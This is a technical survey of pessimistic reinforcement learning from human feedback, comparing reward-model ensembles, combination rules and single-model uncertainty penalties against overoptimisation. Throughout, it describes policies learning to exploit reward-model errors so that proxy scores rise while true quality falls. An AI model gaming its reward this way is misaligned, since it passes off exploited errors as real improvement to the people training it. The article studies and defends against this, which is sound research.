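# Reward model ensembles versus single reward models for pessimistic reinforcement learning from human feedback

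## How a learned reward fails when a model is trained against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as how good a summary is or how helpful a reply is. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any prompt and response a single score. The language model, called the policy, then trains to earn high scores. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is still a standard stage in training chat models.

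A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes, especially on text unlike its training data. A policy strongly optimised against it will learn to exploit those mistakes as well as make real improvements. Pessimistic methods lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain, so that the policy gains little from high scores based on weak evidence. The measure of uncertainty can come from disagreement among several reward models trained for the same task (an ensemble), or from the internals of a single reward model, which takes less compute.

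### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model.

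The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model with a small linear layer on top. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector, the last-layer embedding, and the linear layer turns that vector into one number. To train it, developers need a link between scores and human choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets

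P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the human's choice one point higher than the other response, and 1.31 when it scores that choice one point lower.

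Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out what follows: anyone can add a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x, a different constant for each prompt if they like, and the fit to the data stays exactly the same. Suppose two reward models score the same responses A and B to one prompt:

- Model 1: A = 2.0, B = 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so P(A preferred) = 0.73.
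- Model 2: A = −3.0, B = −4.0. The difference is 1.0, so P(A preferred) = 0.73.

Both models score A one point above B, so the constant does no harm when either is used alone. When their scores are compared, however, the lower one always comes from Model 2, and the five-point gap looks like strong disagreement. Any method that estimates uncertainty from the raw scores of several models must first account for this constant difference.

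C(x) varies from prompt to prompt, so shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount does not remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Alternatively, subtracting the reward of a fixed reference response to the same prompt cancels C(x) exactly.

### Pushing the score up

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates. The objective has two parts:

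maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that implementations typically give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply the penalty at every token. A reference response, unlike the reference policy, is a single answer whose reward is subtracted from that of the policy's answer.

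The optimal policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The constant C(x) drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Errors in the reward affect these probabilities exponentially. At β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be relative to other responses. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

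Best-of-n sampling gets a similar effect with no training at all. The reference policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest scorer. The standard formula for how far this moves the output from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 8.4 for n = 12,500. Distance grows very slowly with n, so going far by this route takes an enormous number of samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the real divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula is close when every single response is improbable enough that the n samples rarely repeat. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition and one-word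 answers do not.

### TL;DR and Anthropic HH

Much of the evidence on pessimistic rewards comes from two public datasets, and each also supplied an early sighting of the problem.

TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote them. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues filtered about three million posts to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. They trained their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with RLHF to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training.

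To test stronger optimisation, the same team trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell short of the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward was anti-correlated with what people preferred. In this failure, called overoptimisation or reward hacking, the proxy reward (the learned score used in training) keeps rising while true quality falls. One weakness of their reward models was a bias towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

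Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") is a dialogue dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's language models and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpful half, they picked the better reply. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply. The base collection holds 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A second batch, with replies selected by an early reward model, adds 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. A third, from models trained with RLHF, adds 22,000 on helpfulness only. The labels are noisier than those of TL;DR, with crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreeing only about 63% of the time.

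Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the first model giving the higher score. Both reward models started from base models with the same pretraining, so they probably shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap therefore understates the problem.

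### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because fitting a curve takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

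The gold reward first rose and then fell, and simple curves described it. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for coefficients fitted to the data (b has nothing to do with the penalty weight β). Then the gain in gold reward is

- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

For best-of-n, the coefficient a is the initial rate of improvement, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), and the improvement is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and bends down more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 and found that they held. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning form cannot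 be right for very small distances, because its slope is infinite at the origin.

Results improved smoothly as the reward model grew. With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, b shrank roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, while a hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. With a larger proxy, the gold score therefore peaks at a higher value and a larger KL divergence. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

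Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the policy leaving the region that the comparisons cover. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it adds anything. Plain noise would not make the gold reward fall rather than level off. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every point gained on the proxy would still be a gain in gold reward, and more optimisation would always help a little. Gao and colleagues' explanation is encouraging for pessimistic methods because it places the errors where the reward model has little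 data, and a decent estimate of epistemic uncertainty (the part that more data could reduce) ought to be high there.

The experiment used a gold reward model in place of human labellers, had no noise in its labels, and did not test for any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup with open models and saw the same rise and fall. They also added a version with 25% of the labels flipped, since human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

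Gao and colleagues could not establish a law for scaling with data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one: the best achievable gold reward grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from the smallest to the largest of these datasets raises the ceiling by about 40%. In their idealised model, the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 nats. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fits nearly as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992, for the smallest proxy with clean labels). The experiments also reweighted or selected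 sampled responses instead of training a policy.

### The KL penalty as the usual safeguard

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, while other regularisers tend to appear with one generation of models and disappear with the next. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

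It is less clear how much the penalty achieves beyond stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, and at any given distance the proxy overstated the gold reward by more. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and Lambert holds that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance. A penalty strong enough to eliminate overoptimisation can also hurt performance. With a single small reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to do so, and final performance dropped significantly.

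Some recent training runs for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. At least one of those runs used rule-based rewards, which check an answer directly, so there was no learned score to exploit. For RLHF, the same paper objects that a KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow a faulty proxy but does not fix the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the policy should move away from the reference policy wherever the improvement is reliable. The penalty for a given departure is the same whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar responses or from none.

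## Pessimistic scores for a single response

A pessimistic score penalizes a response when the evidence for its reward is weak, which the KL penalty cannot do. It replaces the reward model's best estimate with a lower but still plausible one, and the gap between the two grows with uncertainty about the reward. Only some kinds of uncertainty should lower the score, because uncertainty that comes from the people who make the comparisons gives a policy little to exploit.

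### Epistemic uncertainty and noise

Suppose two reward models each give a 50% chance that people will prefer one summary to another. For a second pair of summaries, one model gives 95% and the other gives 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. Both models predict that people are split on the first pair, and more data would not change that prediction. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the judgements themselves. The uncertainty about the second pair is epistemic, because at least one model is badly wrong and more data would show which.

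A standard formula separates the two. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers the first summary and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the reward model, whose correct parameters are unknown. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term, the epistemic part, measures how much the models' predictions differ. The second is the noise that each model predicts in the human choice. The total is 0.25 for both pairs above, but it is all noise for the first pair, while for the second pair 0.2025 is epistemic and 0.0475 is noise.

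As Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) explain in *RewardUQ*, the Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and places all the noise in the human choice. Any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic. Some reward models instead predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, and a large variance may only mean that people disagree.

Pessimistic methods mostly target epistemic uncertainty. If thousands of comparisons show that people are evenly split, the reward model's estimate is good and there is no large error for the policy to exploit. Label noise still matters indirectly, because noisy labels carry less information and so leave more epistemic uncertainty. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their labels, the reward models in their ensemble disagreed much more from the start of policy training.

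*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) argues for penalising both kinds and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The experiments used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators, so they provide little evidence about whether a penalty for human disagreement would help a language model.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

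The estimate for the highest-scoring option is too high on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that every response has a true reward of zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 among three responses, 1.77 among 16 and 3.24 among 1,000. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest estimate, so it is subject to this effect. Other fields call the effect the winner's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can arise even when a model is highly accurate on its training data.

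If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated but is still the best choice. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much less certain than others. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) show this in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* with a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses between actions after seeing a fixed record of earlier trials. If each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average over N trials has a standard error of 1/√N.

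Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has been tried 100 times, so its estimated value has a standard error of 0.1. Twenty other actions are worth nothing and have been tried once each, so their estimates have a standard error of 1. One of the worthless actions will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. Each action's error averages zero, but the error of the chosen action is positive on average because the same data determined both the error and the choice. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. In RLHF, the barely tried actions correspond to responses unlike anything in the comparison data.

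In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option also had the least certain reward estimate. A policy trained on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of performing worse than random choice. Accounting for the variance of each estimate reduced that chance to 0.15%. The variances were known in the simulation, but they are hard to estimate for a real reward model.

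### The lower confidence bound

Online reinforcement learning methods can add a bonus to the estimated rewards of uncertain actions, so that the agent tries them and learns what they are worth. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, so they can't correct an overestimate by collecting more data. They therefore subtract a penalty instead, as the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The result is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward probably exceeds.

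RLHF with a fixed reward model is offline in this sense. The policy can generate any number of new responses, but no person will compare them.

Jin and colleagues proved what the penalty achieves. Write μ(a) for the true reward of action a, m(a) for its estimate and Γ(a) for the penalty. They require that, with high probability, |m(a) − μ(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for *all* actions at once. The learner then picks the action â with the highest m(a) − Γ(a). If a* is the best action, the one-step version of the proof takes a single line:

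μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and last steps use the bound on the errors, and the middle one holds because â has the highest penalised estimate. The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the *best* action, however uncertain the estimates for the other actions are. Without the penalty, the same argument gives a loss of up to Γ(a*) + Γ(â), and Γ(â) can be very large when the chosen action has not been tried enough. For a language model, the comparisons therefore need to cover good responses well, but not every possible bad one.

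It is hard to make the bound hold for all actions at once. In the example with twenty worthless actions, one of them still wins about 20% of the time with a penalty of two standard errors, and between 1% and 2% of the time with a penalty of three. A policy chooses among vastly more than twenty responses. Jin and colleagues also derive a valid Γ for problems that are linear in known features, but nobody has proven one valid for a large neural reward model. RLHF methods keep the subtraction but replace Γ with an estimate.

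*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n by scoring each response as r − λα, where r is the reward, α is an uncertainty estimate computed from the reward model's internal features, and λ sets the penalty's strength. On grade-school maths problems, choosing from 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%. The penalty cannot make the reward itself informative, however, and on a set of harder reasoning tasks from another domain, where the reward model was a poor guide to good answers, ranking by low uncertainty alone (22.1%) beat both the combined score (11.0%) and reward alone (1.7%).

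### Four ways to combine several scores

With an ensemble, the spread of the members' scores supplies the uncertainty estimate. Take five reward models and two responses to the same prompt:

- Response A scores 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3.
- Response B scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1.

The five models give A similar, fairly good scores. Four of them give B a much higher score, and the fifth gives it a bad one. R₁ to R_k are the k scores, μ is their mean and σ² is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 0.02 for A and 4 for B. Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty, and Eisenstein and colleagues also tested a penalty based on the standard deviation σ.

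| Rule | Formula | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 2.10 | 3.00 | B |
| Worst-case optimisation (WCO) | min Rᵢ | 1.90 | −1.00 | A |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), λ = 0.5 | μ − λσ² | 2.09 | 1.00 | A |
| UWO, λ = 0.1 | μ − λσ² | 2.10 | 2.60 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − σ | 1.96 | 1.00 | A |

The mean is not pessimistic because it reduces the effect of one member's overestimate without removing it, so a policy can still gain by exploiting a single faulty model. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, which gives B a score of 4 and ignores the outlying score.

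WCO uses the lowest score in the ensemble, which is not an overestimate if at least one member does not overrate the response. It has no λ to tune, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. A single member that wrongly gives good responses low scores can also make their WCO scores low. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the other rules they tested.

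In UWO, λ sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers a response's score, and λ = 0 ignores disagreement entirely. In this example, the ranking changes at λ ≈ 0.23. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n, which is above that threshold, and 0.1 in PPO runs, which is below it, but their reward models' scores may be on a different scale from the scores here.

UWO's ranking can change with the scale of the scores because variance has squared units. If every score in the example were three times as large, B's mean would be 9 and its variance 36. At λ = 0.1, B would then score 5.4 and A about 6.3, reversing their ranking. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance gives the same ranking at any scale.

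The ten scores are not enough to tell whether the fifth model is right about B. If it is wrong, every rule that picks A rejects the better response. The reason to risk this loss is that searching for high-scoring responses, as a policy does, turns up overrated ones far more often than chance would.

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the five models share a common zero, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee. Suppose the first model's constant C(x) for this prompt were 10 lower, making its scores −8 for A and −6 for B. Both minimums would then come from this model, and WCO would rank B higher. The mean would still rank B above A by 0.9 points.

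Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and found that the models gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may come from the additive constant in each model's scores, which preference training doesn't determine.

Centring the scores before combining them removes the constants. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward proportional to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The method trains several such policies, subtracts from each implied reward its average over held-out responses to the same prompt, and then takes the minimum of the centred rewards.

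### One formula behind the rules

These rules began as heuristics, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, WCO and UWO from a single formula. The paper is purely theoretical.

The derivation treats a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble of K models, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. Now imagine an adversary who may replace p with another distribution Q in order to lower the expected reward, but who must pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

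r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, define a version of p tilted towards low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Taking logarithms gives r = −β log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − β log C. Substituting this for r in the total gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore −β log C, or

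**r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].**

For response B at β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the score of −1 from 20% to 97%, which lowers the expected reward from 3 to −0.87. Adding the penalty of 1.45 for changing the weights gives a pessimistic reward of 0.58.

**The mean.** When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, so the adversary leaves it alone and r̃ is the mean. A series expansion gives the same answer:

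r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the unusual scores are low. Every term except μ approaches zero as β grows.

**The minimum.** When β is close to zero, changes cost almost nothing and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. To see this in the formula, take the lowest score R_min outside the logarithm:

r̃ = R_min − β log[(1/K) · Σ e^(−(Rᵢ − R_min)/β)].

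As β approaches zero, each member that gave the lowest score contributes 1 to the sum, and every other term goes to zero. The logarithm therefore approaches a constant, β times that constant goes to zero, and only R_min remains.

**UWO.** If p is a normal distribution, the series stops after its second term, leaving r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β). This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

An ensemble's scores are a handful of separate points, so for them UWO is only an approximation. Response B is a hard case, with four identical scores and one far below:

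| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.10 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.09 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.08 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.02 | −0.84 | −17.00 |

The exact value never falls below −1, because no reweighting of the five scores can have a mean below the lowest score, and the adversary's penalty can only raise the value. UWO can, because the tail of a normal distribution extends downwards without limit. It gives B a lower score than any of the five models did when β is below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1 when they estimate the variance, which raises it from 4 to 5 and the threshold to β = 0.625. UWO's error can change which response is preferred, since at β = 0.1 it ranks B below a response that all five models score at −5, even though no model scores B below −1.

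Values of β this small are common if β is also the weight of the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both, which sets λ to 1/(2β) instead of leaving it free. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two need not be equal. The λ used in practice can be far from 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

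The formula also has an optimistic version. In a common Bayesian reading of the RLHF objective, a response succeeds with probability proportional to e^(r/β). Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward leads to β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. For response B at β = 1, it gives 3.78. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify lowering a reward. Lowering it is justified because training will push the policy toward responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

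### Estimating the penalty from a few members

Five scores are too few to estimate a variance accurately. Hahami and colleagues note that for normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten, and 10% for about 200. A penalty based on five members therefore varies a lot by chance from one response to the next, and a policy can benefit from responses on which the members happen to agree.

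The exact formula has the same problem. With few ensemble members, its result is too high on average because a small sample often misses the low scores that affect it most. At small β, a single low score dominates the result. Hahami and colleagues recommend the UWO form as the default for small ensembles because skew and higher-order terms are even harder to estimate than the variance.

A larger ensemble would not help if its members were wrong in the same way. The penalty is useful only if the variance is calibrated, meaning large where the reward model's errors are large. Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to training labels, which are the same whether annotators hold a preference with 51% or 99% confidence. They suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and training on it.

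Yang and colleagues measured calibration for several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model, built on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The predicted preference probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower bounds by less than 0.01. The measure for the bounds counts only those that are too narrow, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. The test also used a fixed benchmark of response pairs, and good calibration on those pairs does not guarantee good calibration on text from a policy trained to get high scores from the reward model.

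## How an ensemble of reward models is built

The members of an ensemble are trained for the same task, usually on the same comparisons, so their differences have to come from another part of training. The simplest method is to vary the random choices made during fine-tuning, while pretraining a separate language model for each member takes the most compute. The choice of method matters because disagreement can reveal an error only if some members do not share it.

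### Seeds and resampled data

The fine-tuning seed sets the random starting weights of a reward model's final linear layer and the order of the comparisons, so training with five seeds produces five somewhat different reward models. Developers can also train each model on its own random sample of the comparisons, which is called bootstrapping.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, varied both the initialization and the training data across ensemble members. Each member had its own random seed for the final layer. For each member, each comparison had a 50% chance of counting double and was otherwise left out. They fine-tuned all the weights of models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons of TL;DR summaries.

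The first test was an indirect check of whether disagreement between the reward models shows where they lack data. If it does, labelling the comparisons on which they disagree most should improve them more than labelling random ones. With a budget of 4,096 labels, it improved them no more than random labelling did.

In the second test, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the true ones. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate the exact error of each prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement among ensemble members and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.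 The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness was in its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because it stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members alike. Extrapolating from their curve, they guess that thousands of members might be enough. They tested only summarisation, using summaries from a fixed dataset. Disagreement between members may be more informative on text from a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model.

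Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text that each model saw. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out TL;DR comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. However, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses among the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave better results than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained models, but getting the same diversity in a larger or newer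 model requires several pretraining runs.

### Giving the members a common zero

Even when the members of an ensemble are diverse, their scores need a common zero before they are combined. Each member's scores for a prompt x include that member's own constant C(x), and differences between these constants distort both the minimum and the variance across members.

In the earlier example, five models score response A at 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3, and response B at 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1. The variances are 0.02 and 4, so B is clearly more uncertain. Lowering the first model's constant by 10 changes the variances to 16.4 for A and 16.0 for B, so A now looks slightly more uncertain. With λ = 0.5, UWO originally ranked A higher, at 2.09 against 1.00. It now ranks B higher, at −7.0 against −8.1, although the difference between each model's scores for the two responses is unchanged.

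The change does not simply add the same amount to both variances. If rᵢ is a member's score without its constant Cᵢ, then

Var(rᵢ + Cᵢ) = Var(rᵢ) + Var(Cᵢ) + 2 Cov(rᵢ, Cᵢ).

The middle term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cannot affect their ranking. The covariance differs between responses, and here it adds 0.4 to A's variance and subtracts 4 from B's.

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the constants during training. Written as a loss to minimise, with r⁺ for the reward of the chosen response and r⁻ for that of the rejected one, their objective for each comparison is

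−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where η is a small positive number. Adding a constant c to both rewards leaves the first term alone and turns the second into η(r⁺ + r⁻ + 2c)², which is smallest when c = −(r⁺ + r⁻)/2. A member that scores a pair at 2.0 and 1.0 pays a penalty of 9η. It can avoid the penalty by moving the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the one-point difference.

The regulariser therefore puts each member's zero halfway between the two responses in a training pair. Members trained on the same pairs share that zero, but members trained on different samples of the data may not. On a new prompt, how closely the zeros match depends on how well the members generalise. Subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference response aligns the zeros on any prompt, and developers need to compute the reference scores only once.

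*RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, and warns that without it, standard deviations can be large for no good reason. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, do not have this problem. The problem also does not explain the weak correlations Gleave and Irving found, because they measured disagreement about the probability that one summary beats another, and any constant added to both rewards cancels in that probability.

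### Separate adapters on one network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained for each ensemble member by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small correction to them. If W₀ is a frozen d × d weight matrix, the adapted matrix is W₀ + BA, where A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix has 16.8 million entries and the correction has about 66,000. Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own A and B.

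*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes a version that fine-tunes the shared network on part of the preference data before freezing it, then trains a separate adapter and linear layer for each ensemble member.

Adapters that start from the same network and learn from the same data can give very similar scores. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, saw this in their ensembles and added a term that makes the adapters differ more. They stack the adapters' A matrices into one matrix, which has the same rank as a single A if all five adapters are identical and five times that rank if they are as different as possible.

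Rank is hard to optimise directly, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) so that scaling up the weights does not raise the ratio. With r = 1, each member's A is a single row. Five identical rows give a ratio of 1, and five perpendicular rows of equal length give √5, or about 2.24. Training maximises this ratio while fitting the comparisons as usual.

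In their experiments, five adapters together trained 4.53% as many parameters as full fine-tuning for a model with 350 million parameters, and 1.25% as many for Llama 2 with 7 billion. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was as follows:

| Reward model | Small model, TL;DR | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Five LoRA members | 69.7% | 71.0% |
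| Five LoRA members with the diversity term | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The diversity term did not improve accuracy on TL;DR, but it kept disagreement rising as the policy's KL divergence grew during training, which a pessimistic penalty needs. Without the term, disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and then barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimised policy.

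The loss does not guarantee this result, however. The diversity term separates the A matrices, but two different matrices can still produce similar scores. The fit to the comparisons also uses only the members' mean score. If one member raised its score for a response and another lowered its own by the same amount, that part of the loss would not change, so the amount of disagreement need not reflect the amount of evidence.

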